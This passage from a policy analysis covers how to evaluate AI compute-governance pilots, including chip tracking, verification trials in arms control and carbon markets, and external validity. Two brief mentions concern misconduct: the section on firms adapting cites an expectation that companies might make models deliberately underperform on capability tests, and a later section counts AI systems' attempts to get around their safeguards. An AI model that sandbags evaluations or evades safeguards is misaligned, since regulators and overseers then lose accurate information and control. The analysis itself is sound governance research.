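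Nvidia has published that count, but apparently no error rates or independent evaluation. The closest thing to an accuracy figure is a Nvidia official's statement in December 2025, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, that the location estimate would be comparable to those of other internet-based services. Such services can often identify the country, but a regulator would need to know how often they get it wrong near a border.

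The technical documentation doesn't fill the gap. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists what an auditor would receive, including serial numbers, a city, a latitude and longitude, and the result of the integrity check. It has no field for how uncertain the location is, so an auditor who sees a point in Johor Bahru can't tell whether the chip could be across the strait in Singapore. The sample record also labels a machine "Verified" although its attestation has failed. The record is only an illustration, but auditors would need a written rule about which result counts.

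Nvidia can now sign these reports digitally. The signature proves that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the location in it is correct.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* change log gives a rough idea of where false alarms might come from. One version fixed a bug that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number, which an inspector might easily mistake for a sign of copied labels. Another fixed a bug that stopped a server from sending its initial inventory if a single chip was not visible to the software. These are ordinary bugs in new software, but a pilot should count the alarms such bugs cause, because honest operators would have to answer for each one.

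According to the log, operators can have the system automatically remove machines that stay offline. The option is off by default, and removed machines stay in the inventory report with the date of removal, so auditors can still check whether they were smuggled.

Nvidia could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. The dashboard already shows the share of machines that have been online over the past ten days, so the company could publish a response rate for all enrolled chips. Nvidia also says it runs hundreds of thousands of chips of its own. It knows where those are, so it could compare their true locations with the software's estimates. An outside evaluator could choose which sites to use.

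One recent case would be worth investigating for the same reason. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report of Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. If the chips were enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, the system either missed them or raised an alarm that nobody acted on in time. If they were not enrolled, the case shows a gap in coverage but is not evidence about the system's accuracy. Nvidia can presumably tell from its own records which of these happened.

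### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to end up in China. Others in the supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

A tracker works in transit, the stage that location checks miss. The authorities, though, were using trackers to investigate particular suspects rather than to measure how common diversion is. If eight of ten tracked shipments had gone to China, that would show that investigators choose their targets well, but smugglers could still be diverting less than 1% of all shipments.

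To estimate the overall rate of diversion, officials would have to put trackers in shipments chosen at random. If 300 tracked shipments all arrived and stayed where they should until the batteries ran out, BIS could be 95% confident that smugglers divert fewer than about 1% of shipments within that time. Most of the buyers would be innocent, so the practice would need a clear legal basis, perhaps a condition in the export licence.

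Smugglers have also learned to look for trackers. Reuters' sources described resellers removing them, and in US court papers one suspect tells another to search the servers carefully. A pilot should therefore have a separate outcome category for trackers that stop reporting. Some will stop because their batteries run out, and the evaluator can estimate how many by putting the same trackers in shipments between Nvidia's own warehouses.

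### Reports from validated data centres

A Data Center Validated End User is an operator that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Avellar and Grunewald note that in return the operator must keep an inventory log and report to BIS twice a year. BIS therefore has a statement of which chips should be on site now, which it doesn't have for most other operators.

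So far this is only a duty to report, and the reports are the operator's own account. To measure how accurate they are, BIS would have to compare them with what inspectors find. It could send inspectors unannounced within a week of receiving a report, have them look for a random sample of the serial numbers in the log, and publish the share they found. There appear to be no published figures of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically BIS carries out even the document checks it already has the authority to do.

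Reporting twice a year also means that a chip that disappears at a random moment will be missing for three months, on average, before the next report is due. A pilot could have half of the operators report monthly to test whether the extra reports reveal enough to justify the work. The results would apply mainly to companies that BIS had already vetted, so a low error rate among them would be weak evidence about a reseller that opened last month.

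### The National AI Research Resource pilot

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of public allocation, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), with other federal agencies and with companies and charities that contributed computing time, data or models. The pilot has since supported several hundred research teams.

That is good evidence that agencies and companies can pool computing power and hand it out, which was not obvious beforehand. It is harder to tell whether the resource produces research that would not otherwise have happened. Counting the projects would overstate the effect, because some teams would have found compute elsewhere. Comparing the winners with the rejected applicants would probably overstate it too, because reviewers pick the stronger proposals, and those teams would probably have done better anyway.

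A partial lottery would solve this. Suppose 200 teams apply and there is enough compute for 100. Reviewers accept the best 40, reject the weakest 40, and draw lots for the remaining 60 places among the 120 teams in the middle, whose ranking is largely guesswork. Suppose that two years later, 42 of the 60 lottery winners (70%) have finished the project they proposed, compared with 27 of the 60 losers (45%).

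The programme could truthfully report that 70% of these projects succeeded. But about 27 of the 42 successes would probably have happened without its help, so it added about 15. The difference in success rates is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 17, so the true number of added successes could be as low as five or as high as 25. If each award cost $100,000 in computing time, the government paid $6 million, or about $400,000 for each additional success. Dividing the total by all 42 successes would give only $143,000.

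## Trials that preceded arms-control treaties and carbon markets

No government has yet turned a pilot with AI chips into a binding rule, so evidence of how trials affect final rules has to come from other fields. Arms control and carbon trading have the longest records. Some of their trials led officials to change the rules that followed, while others mainly helped officials win acceptance for rules they had already drafted.

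### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

A calibration error lay behind many of these accusations. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the waves that reach distant stations. The American formula relied largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so it overestimated explosions in most other places. For an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that an Air Force review panel agreed in 1977 that Soviet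 readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. (Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, which the administrations they criticise opposed.)

Officials also misdescribed the random error. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, because the method was accurate to within a factor of two. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a country that wanted to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

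The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site instead, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. But a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for an explosion near the limit.

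In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and designed a joint test of methods for measuring nuclear explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would set off one explosion at its own test site, and both would measure it. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

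On the day of the second explosion, the US government announced that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). This was premature as a judgement of CORRTEX's accuracy. CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada explosion, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists, using the method that the US government had dismissed, estimated 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency said was the planned yield.

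Even this embarrassing result is weak evidence of which method was better. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could plausibly have given any reading from 108 to 182 kilotons. If one method is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and another to within a factor of two, and both measure two explosions of known yield, a standard statistical test has only about a 27% chance of detecting the difference. With ten explosions, the chance is about 90%.

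The experiment was more useful for calibration. It gave the Americans an on-site measurement of an explosion at the Soviet site, and the Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. A 1988 study for Congress had concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Combining two independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. This reduces only random error, so a bias shared by all the methods, such as a wrong correction for the rock, would remain.

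The final rules allow both seismic and on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons, and inspections of tests above 35 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). A document published by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the United States was already demanding on-site measurement above 50 kilotons before the experiment. The experiment therefore did more to make that demand acceptable than to change it.

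The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification on 11 December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay mainly on disputes in Washington over whether to restrict testing at all. Both accounts could be right if the experiment removed a technical objection that opponents of a test ban had found useful.

The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the ratified treaty. CORRTEX also could not be used on secret tests, because it requires knowing where the bomb is and drilling a hole next to it.

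### Three rehearsals for a worldwide network

Detecting secret nuclear explosions requires a network of monitoring stations that operates continuously. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design one. The group held three large trials of the network before 1996, when countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

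*Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)* (North and Basham, 1985) reports that Canada took part in the first test from 15 October to 15 December 1984. National teams took basic measurements, such as wave arrival times, from their recordings and sent the measurements to experimental data centres over the network that weather services use.

The second test, in 1991, added the recordings themselves. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days, and that centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed them. Communications worked well, and fewer than 2% of the 36,000 messages had formatting errors. The results were less impressive:

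- All four centres had reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins.
- About 20% of the 65,000 detected signals arrived after the deadline.
- The centres couldn't match more than half of the signals to any event.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts but had poor coverage of Africa and South America.

The test also did not address whether a recorded event was an earthquake or an explosion, a question that matters a great deal to a treaty's members.

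The experts then redesigned the system around a single data centre and began a third test on 1 January 1995. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, describes a network of 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, with data from 45 countries. Treaty negotiations had started a year earlier, and *Norway's NDC* (1996) says that giving the negotiators technical information was as important an aim as testing the design.

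This trial shaped the treaty's final rules. According to the Conference on Disarmament, the group drafted technical specifications for the treaty's seismic stations and tried them during the test. The test's planning team also prepared the *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995). The treaty lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the design being tested, which had about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations.

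The trial network also missed some events. NORSAR (1995), a Norwegian seismic observatory, listed 207 events that its own instruments had located between January and August 1995 but that were missing from the test's bulletin. Such a list shows how much the network misses, just as planted violations show how much an inspection misses.

Locations were also imprecise. The aim was to locate each event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 18 km. For moderate events in the first 18 months, the 90% confidence area averaged about 8,000 square kilometres worldwide, a circle with a radius of 50 km. According to Ringdal, much of the remaining work was calibration, which had also been the problem with the Soviet yields.

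Two of Ringdal's organisational lessons apply to almost any trial. Recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than expected, and often required money or technical help from another participant. The experts who evaluated the network knew it well but did not run it, and they used procedures planned before the system was built.

The test network catalogued 99,212 events before the permanent data centre in Vienna took over in February 2000. The permanent system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. Although the trial led to a working system, the treaty still isn't in force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

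### Practising chemical inspections

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention had to let inspectors into ordinary factories. Companies feared for their trade secrets, and armed forces worried that inspectors would see equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

Starting in 1988, more than a dozen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results in Geneva. A national team acted as the international inspectors, compared production records with the equipment on site, and sometimes took samples. The trials helped negotiators judge how much information inspectors needed and which parts of it companies wanted to protect.

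Britain also rehearsed challenge inspections, which one country can demand at short notice at any site in another, including a military base. These rehearsals helped develop "managed access". Under this procedure, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying.

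The United States proposed much more intrusive inspections in 1984 but retreated from that position in 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, includes managed access and lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. The rehearsals therefore seem to have influenced the text, although the American change of position mattered too.

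In most of these trials, the host country chose the site and its own officials played the inspectors. The trials were a reasonable way to learn whether factories and bases could tolerate an inspection, but a poor test of whether inspectors would catch a determined cheat. Real challenge inspections have not tested this either, because no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

### Europe's first carbon permits

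The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations and factories to surrender one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Officials described its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, as "learning by doing", but the rules were binding on more than 10,000 sites, which faced a fine of €40 for each missing permit.

Governments gave almost all the permits away. They had no reliable emissions data for individual sites, so they based the number of permits on estimates, and companies that estimated high stood to receive more. For 2005, governments issued about 2.1 billion permits for about 2.0 billion tonnes of emissions, a surplus of roughly 4%.

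Traders learned of the surplus of permits only in spring 2006, when the first verified emissions figures came out. The permit price was about €30 in April, roughly halved within days, and was down to a few cents by the end of 2007. Companies couldn't carry first-phase permits over to 2008, so a spare permit was worth nothing at the end of the phase.

The first phase changed the later rules. The European Commission used verified emissions to cut the national plans for the second phase, which put the cap about 6.5% below the 2005 level. The fine rose to €100, and companies could keep unused permits for later phases. The break between the first two phases also kept the collapse in permit prices from spreading. In late 2007, contracts for 2008 permits traded at around €20 while 2007 permits were nearly worthless.

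The trial ran during three years of steady growth, so it didn't test how the system would cope with a recession. Industrial output fell sharply after 2008, and companies could now save the permits they no longer needed. The surplus grew to about 2 billion permits by 2013. Letting companies keep permits had removed the cause of the 2007 price collapse, but it also allowed a much larger surplus to depress prices for years.

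The lesson for compute permits is to spend a year collecting audited chip counts before issuing the permits. Companies should not be able to get more permits by reporting more chips, or they will inflate their figures, as happened in Europe.

### China's regional markets

In 2011 the Chinese government chose five cities and two provinces to try out carbon trading. All seven markets opened between June 2013 and June 2014, each with its own rules. Together they covered nearly 3,000 emitters in more than 20 industries. By June 2021 participants had traded permits covering about 480 million tonnes of emissions for 11.4 billion yuan, an average of about 24 yuan a tonne. Individual prices ranged from a few yuan to more than 100.

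The seven regions in China's carbon-market pilots differed in their industries and wealth as well as their rules, so comparing them is a weak test of the rules. If permits cost more in Shenzhen than in Chongqing, for example, the rules may have had little to do with it. Assigning the rules by lottery would not have helped much with only seven regions.

The national market opened in July 2021 at 48 yuan a tonne. It initially covered about 2,200 power companies, which emitted roughly 4.5 billion tonnes a year. Companies receive permits according to how much electricity they generate, so the market started without a fixed national cap. Some pilots had already allocated permits to power stations in a similar way.

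It is hard to tell how much the pilots influenced these rules, but they did build skills. Hubei, one of the pilot provinces, took charge of the national permit register, and Shanghai took charge of the trading platform.

Dishonest data remained a problem after the pilots. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly named four firms that had worked on companies' emissions reports, for offences such as falsifying coal tests. A power company could save money on permits if its coal appeared to contain less carbon, and power companies often paid the firms that prepared their figures. Compute permits could create the same incentive if developers hired the people who audited their chip use.

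### Comparing what is measured

A rule can directly limit physical quantities such as the yield of a nuclear test or carbon dioxide emissions, but a compute limit is only a proxy for capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that proving a model stayed below such a limit would still leave open whether the limit addresses the danger. Calibration could correct a biased estimate of a Soviet explosion's yield, but it could not fix a compute limit that had stopped tracking capability.

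Seismologists also get daily practice from earthquakes, and they can find errors in a test-ban network easily by comparing its records with the lists other agencies publish. Location checks on chips can be tested in a partly similar way, using the many chips whose owners are honest and whose positions are known. Analysts have fewer chances to practise searching for hidden data centres, but evaluators could ask them to find ordinary ones from power and satellite data without telling them where to look.

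Checking how chips are used also puts more secrets at risk than seismic monitoring does, because it can involve a company's models, data and code, while a distant seismic station reveals little about a bomb's design. The chemical trials are a better precedent here because protecting the host's secrets was one of their main purposes.

### Comparing the speed of change

The nuclear experts could spend 20 years on their network because seismic waves behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976. But Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown about 170-fold between the 1991 and 1995 seismic tests. A trial of location checks might stay relevant for that long, since distances don't change, but a trial of a particular FLOP limit would not.

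If demand for compute permits doubled every six months, a 4% surplus like the one in the European carbon market would disappear in about ten days. A regulator would then find it harder to forecast growth than to count today's chips, but would still need the count to give the forecast an accurate starting point.

Ansari also finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as hardware that counts a chip's operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such a mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it. Waiting for a finished device before starting trials would therefore use up much of the decade. The seismic group instead tested what it had, redesigned it and tested again.

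### Comparing how far the parties cooperate

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each government invited the other's scientists to its test site. Countries volunteered their data for the seismic trials, and hosts volunteered their factories for the chemical trials. An agreement between two governments to limit AI training could begin with similar cooperation, but export controls are a harder case because their targets won't volunteer.

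In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that suitable preparation could make treaty rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips no harder to verify than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker acknowledges that governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority and so are probably less willing to accept costly verification.

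The strongest systems for checking compliance with non-proliferation, arms-limitation and test-ban agreements have no known major failures, but they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three attempts and inspectors detected all three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. The record also leaves out any violation that went undetected.

The failures are more informative. An earlier nuclear inspection system concentrated on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. A compute trial in which inspectors visit only registered data centres would likewise miss secret ones, however well it went.

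All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it legal powers that officials can quickly extend. This advice is sound even if the nuclear record is less perfect than it looks. But it requires everyone to treat the first version as incomplete, because a government that thinks the system is finished after a successful trial will have no reason to close the gaps.

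Two governments could also run a joint experiment on compute, which would be much cheaper to repeat than one on nuclear explosions. Each side might run ten one-day jobs on 1,000 H100s, varying the computation per job up to about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, and seal the true figures beforehand. The other side would estimate each job's computation from power readings, network traffic and chip records. Ten jobs would be enough to distinguish a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 from one accurate to within a factor of two. In a second round, the hosts would try to make half the jobs look smaller than they were, to test the methods against deception as well as ordinary error.

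## What test results do and do not show about full adoption

A joint experiment on 1,000 chips would not settle how the same methods would perform on millions. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Even a sound test can mislead about full adoption because its participants may be unusual, its scale is small, firms have not yet adapted to the scheme, its results go out of date, and the disaster that matters most is too rare to observe.

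### Early participants are rarely typical

The best evidence on unusual participants comes from trials on household electricity use. The company Opower mails people a letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized houses and suggests ways to save. By early 2013, utilities had started 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

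The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% in the first ten and 1.26% in the later 101. Allcott tried two ways of adjusting the forecast for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating. The adjusted forecasts were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, and the second was worse than no adjustment. Errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

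Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Investor-owned utilities, whose customers responded less, tended to wait for other utilities' results. Little of this selection was deliberate, apart from the choice of heavy users. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to find the first ten, with little idea where the letters would work best.

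A pilot of customer checks on chip rentals would probably have a larger bias, because cloud providers with barred customers would stay out. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a provider keen enough to volunteer may already screen its customers well, so a new procedure would add little.

An evaluator can look for this bias in the pilot's records by comparing each site's result with the date it joined. Opower sites that started a year later saved 0.17 points less on average. A decline like that suggests that sites that haven't joined yet would do even worse.

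The most reliable remedy is to draw sites at random from everyone the scheme will cover. Opower's site results had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have been within about 0.14 points of the overall average. The average of the first ten actual sites was off by about 0.4 points. This error shrank slowly as more self-selected sites were added, and didn't approach that of random selection until the last 10 to 30 sites.

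If refusals make a lottery impossible, the evaluator can at least report the worst case. Suppose 60 of 100 cloud providers join a pilot and catch 70% of the invented shell companies that testers send them. If the other 40 would catch between 0% and 70%, the average for all 100 is between 42% and 70%. Testing some of the 40 under a legal order would narrow that range.

### A larger scheme strains agencies and moves prices

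Suppose an office can close 100 alarms a month. In the simplest model of a queue, where alarms arrive at random and take varying times to close, the average time from an alarm's arrival to its closing is 1 / (100 − alarms arriving per month) months.

| Alarms a month | Average time to close one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 hours |
| 50 | 14 hours |
| 90 | 3 days |
| 99 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Keeps growing |

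An office that can close 100 alarms a month would keep up with a pilot that produced ten a month, or even 50, so officials would see no sign of trouble. If full adoption produced 10,000 a month, the backlog would grow by 9,900 every month.

Hiring a hundred times as many investigators would solve this only if the new ones were as good as the original ones. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But Allcott recounts that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better with drugs. Inspecting a data centre also takes skill, so the hundredth team may not match the first team's detection rate.

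If alarms take longer to close in the pilot's busiest weeks, the office is closer to its limit than it appears from the average. The agency can find that limit by spending one month giving a few investigators as many alarms as each would get under full adoption. This would not show whether courts or foreign officials could also keep up.

The effect of full adoption on chip prices is harder to test in advance. Suppose chip production is fixed for the year, and firms that normally buy 60% of all chips must cut their purchases by a fifth under a new cap. Buyers outside the cap must then absorb another 12% of the supply, which raises their share from 40% to 52%. If they buy about 1% more chips for each 1% fall in price, the price must fall by about 23%.

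Now suppose a pilot applies the same cap to firms that buy only 1% of chips. The cap leaves 0.2% of the supply for other buyers, and the price falls by about 0.2%, which nobody would notice. The evaluator would correctly report that the capped firms bought 20% fewer chips. But in both cases, other buyers took every chip the capped firms gave up. Over several years, a lower price would lead manufacturers to make fewer chips, so a permanent cap would reduce the total somewhat, but a short pilot can't show by how much.

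One partial remedy is to model the whole chip market, using past price changes to estimate how buyers would respond. Another is to phase the scheme in. AI Futures Project suggests first requiring companies to spend about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share low enough to be acceptable even if all of it effectively went to improving capabilities, and raising it to around 25% once the details are worked out. Officials could compare prices and caseloads at each step, but they would not see a problem that begins only at 25% until they reached that level.

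### Firms adapt to rules that last

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people base their decisions on the policy they expect. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to pilot programs as well as to forecasts from old data.

For example, suppose that moving a developer's work to a country outside a permit scheme costs $20 million and then saves $3 million a month. During a six-month pilot the move would save only $18 million, so the developer stays. Under a permanent scheme the move pays for itself in the seventh month. Officials who saw nobody leave during the pilot would therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody would leave under a permanent scheme. A temporary limit can also look more effective than it is because firms may postpone their training runs until it ends.

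In its popular form, Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose 80% of past smuggling went through companies less than a year old. A rule requiring extra checks on new companies would do very well in a backtest, but it would become less effective after adoption if smugglers started buying older companies.

Tests of AI capability have the same weakness. AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability if a high score triggered stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the models further on the tested tasks. A scheme that used a capability test as a second trigger alongside a compute threshold would need a check of that kind.

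Companies adapted to the US chip controls over several years. After the first controls in October 2022, Chinese companies could legally buy chips designed to fall just below the limits. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the October 2023 update appears to have covered the relevant chips, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. Other companies turned to renting chips abroad. Backtesting the 2023 definition on the chips then for sale would have correctly shown which ones it covered, but would have led to wrong conclusions about who could get computing power.

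The next move could be a shift to chips made beyond the rule's reach. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's own chip development, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The model shows that strict controls could backfire in this way, but not at what level of strictness.

During a pilot, an evaluator should watch for results that fade in the later months and for activity just outside the boundary, such as growing chip imports in a neighbouring country or a cluster of data centres just below a limit. Such a cluster is hard to interpret. In He's simulation, described earlier, a more precise rule could make the signal that enforcers see cleaner even if firms' conduct didn't change. An evaluator therefore benefits from an independent measure, such as power use, taken before the rule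 was announced.

Evaluators can also run a tabletop exercise in which players assume the rule will last five years, which makes expensive ways around it worth considering. For the rule itself, He's simulation includes possible defences such as moving the threshold, randomising how close to the limit enforcement begins, and adding a second, outcome-based rule. All of these work best against adaptations someone has already thought of.

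### How long a result lasts

A test result also becomes outdated as the technology changes. If a result holds until some quantity has grown by a factor of *m*, and that quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, the result lasts ln *m* / ln *g* years. The growth rates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which was current in early November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
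|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5 months | 17 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 69 months |

By the end of a year-long pilot, the market could thus be selling 2.5 times as much computing power per quarter as at the start. The mix of chips changes too, and tests of Nvidia's tracking software reveal little about TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

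The rate at which algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises what seems to be the same study, which covered 231 language models and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year.

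Other estimates are far apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of only about 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, with a range from one to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 by tracking, for each level of capability, the model that reached it with the least training compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.)

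These differences matter for the remote-access rule, whose limit allows about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, as calculated earlier. The next table shows how long it would be until a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today fits within that allowance.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 37 months |
| The 2024 study | 2.7× | 18 months |
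| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 10 months |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 6 months |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 4 months |

MIRI's estimate is closest to the question a regulator would ask, because barred companies are mostly trying to catch up and can learn from the leaders. But it follows the most efficient model at each level, so it describes the best follower rather than a typical one. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is based on three families of Meta's Llama models. The newest family alone would give an estimate of 20, though the paper presents that figure as doubtful. An evaluator who plans with a factor of about three should still check whether the limit would still work at a factor of 16.

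Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the Transformer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an equally big improvement on some benchmarks. A test result could therefore hold for two years and then fail within a few months.

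Changes in training methods can cause such a failure. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that laws in the United States, the EU, the UK and China largely assume that more capable AI will come from bigger initial training runs, and that the shift to inference-time reasoning threatens to undermine these laws. Running models is also getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents.

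A sudden acceleration in AI capabilities would be a good reason to repeat old tests, but an evaluator could easily detect one that hasn't happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a statistical method that, in simulated data, usually detects a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. When the simulated speed hadn't changed, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. An alarm would therefore justify rerunning a backtest, which takes days, but not rewriting a law.

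An evaluator can also attach an expiry condition to each result, such as "valid until frontier training compute has grown tenfold". Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which technologies a control covers. But the law may not keep up. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no automatic formula for making them.

Some test results should stay valid longer than others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that whoever has more compute will very probably remain ahead as efficiency improves. A finding that a control keeps a rival at a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore stay relevant longer than a finding that it keeps the rival below a particular capability. The compute finding is useful if the aim is to preserve a lead, but much less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level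 of capability that every developer eventually reaches.

### A quiet year proves almost nothing

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a scheme and 0.5% with it. A year without a catastrophe is then 99% likely without the scheme and 99.5% likely with it, so observing such a year barely helps to show whether the scheme reduces the risk. An evaluator would need to observe about 4,700 years with the scheme and another 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

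Waiting for failures is also unacceptable when a single failure could be irreversible. AI Futures Project therefore wants independent assessors to estimate each company's risk in advance, and would combine their estimates in a weighted average. Its example limit is a 1% risk per month, which it admits is enormously high compared with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

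Aircraft engineers calculate risk from the failure rates of parts they can test, because flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. They can also check their methods against a long accident record. AI risk assessors have no comparable record and no agreed list of parts, so their estimates depend much more on judgment. They will also face pressure from the companies they assess.

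Less serious incidents are easier to count. If attempts by AI systems to get around their safeguards fell from 40 a year to 20 under a scheme, the drop would probably not be due to chance. But it would be evidence of lower catastrophic risk only if catastrophes develop from incidents like these and companies hadn't become worse at reporting them.

The claim that compliance lowers risk therefore rests on argument. It depends on whether compute is still a good proxy for capability, which is disputed, and on whether slower progress makes AI safer. AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, calls pace an imperfect proxy for risk. A report on a pilot should keep this argument separate from its measurements. For example, a finding that 94% of firms complied would not by itself show that the scheme reduced risk.

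### What partial tests can still settle

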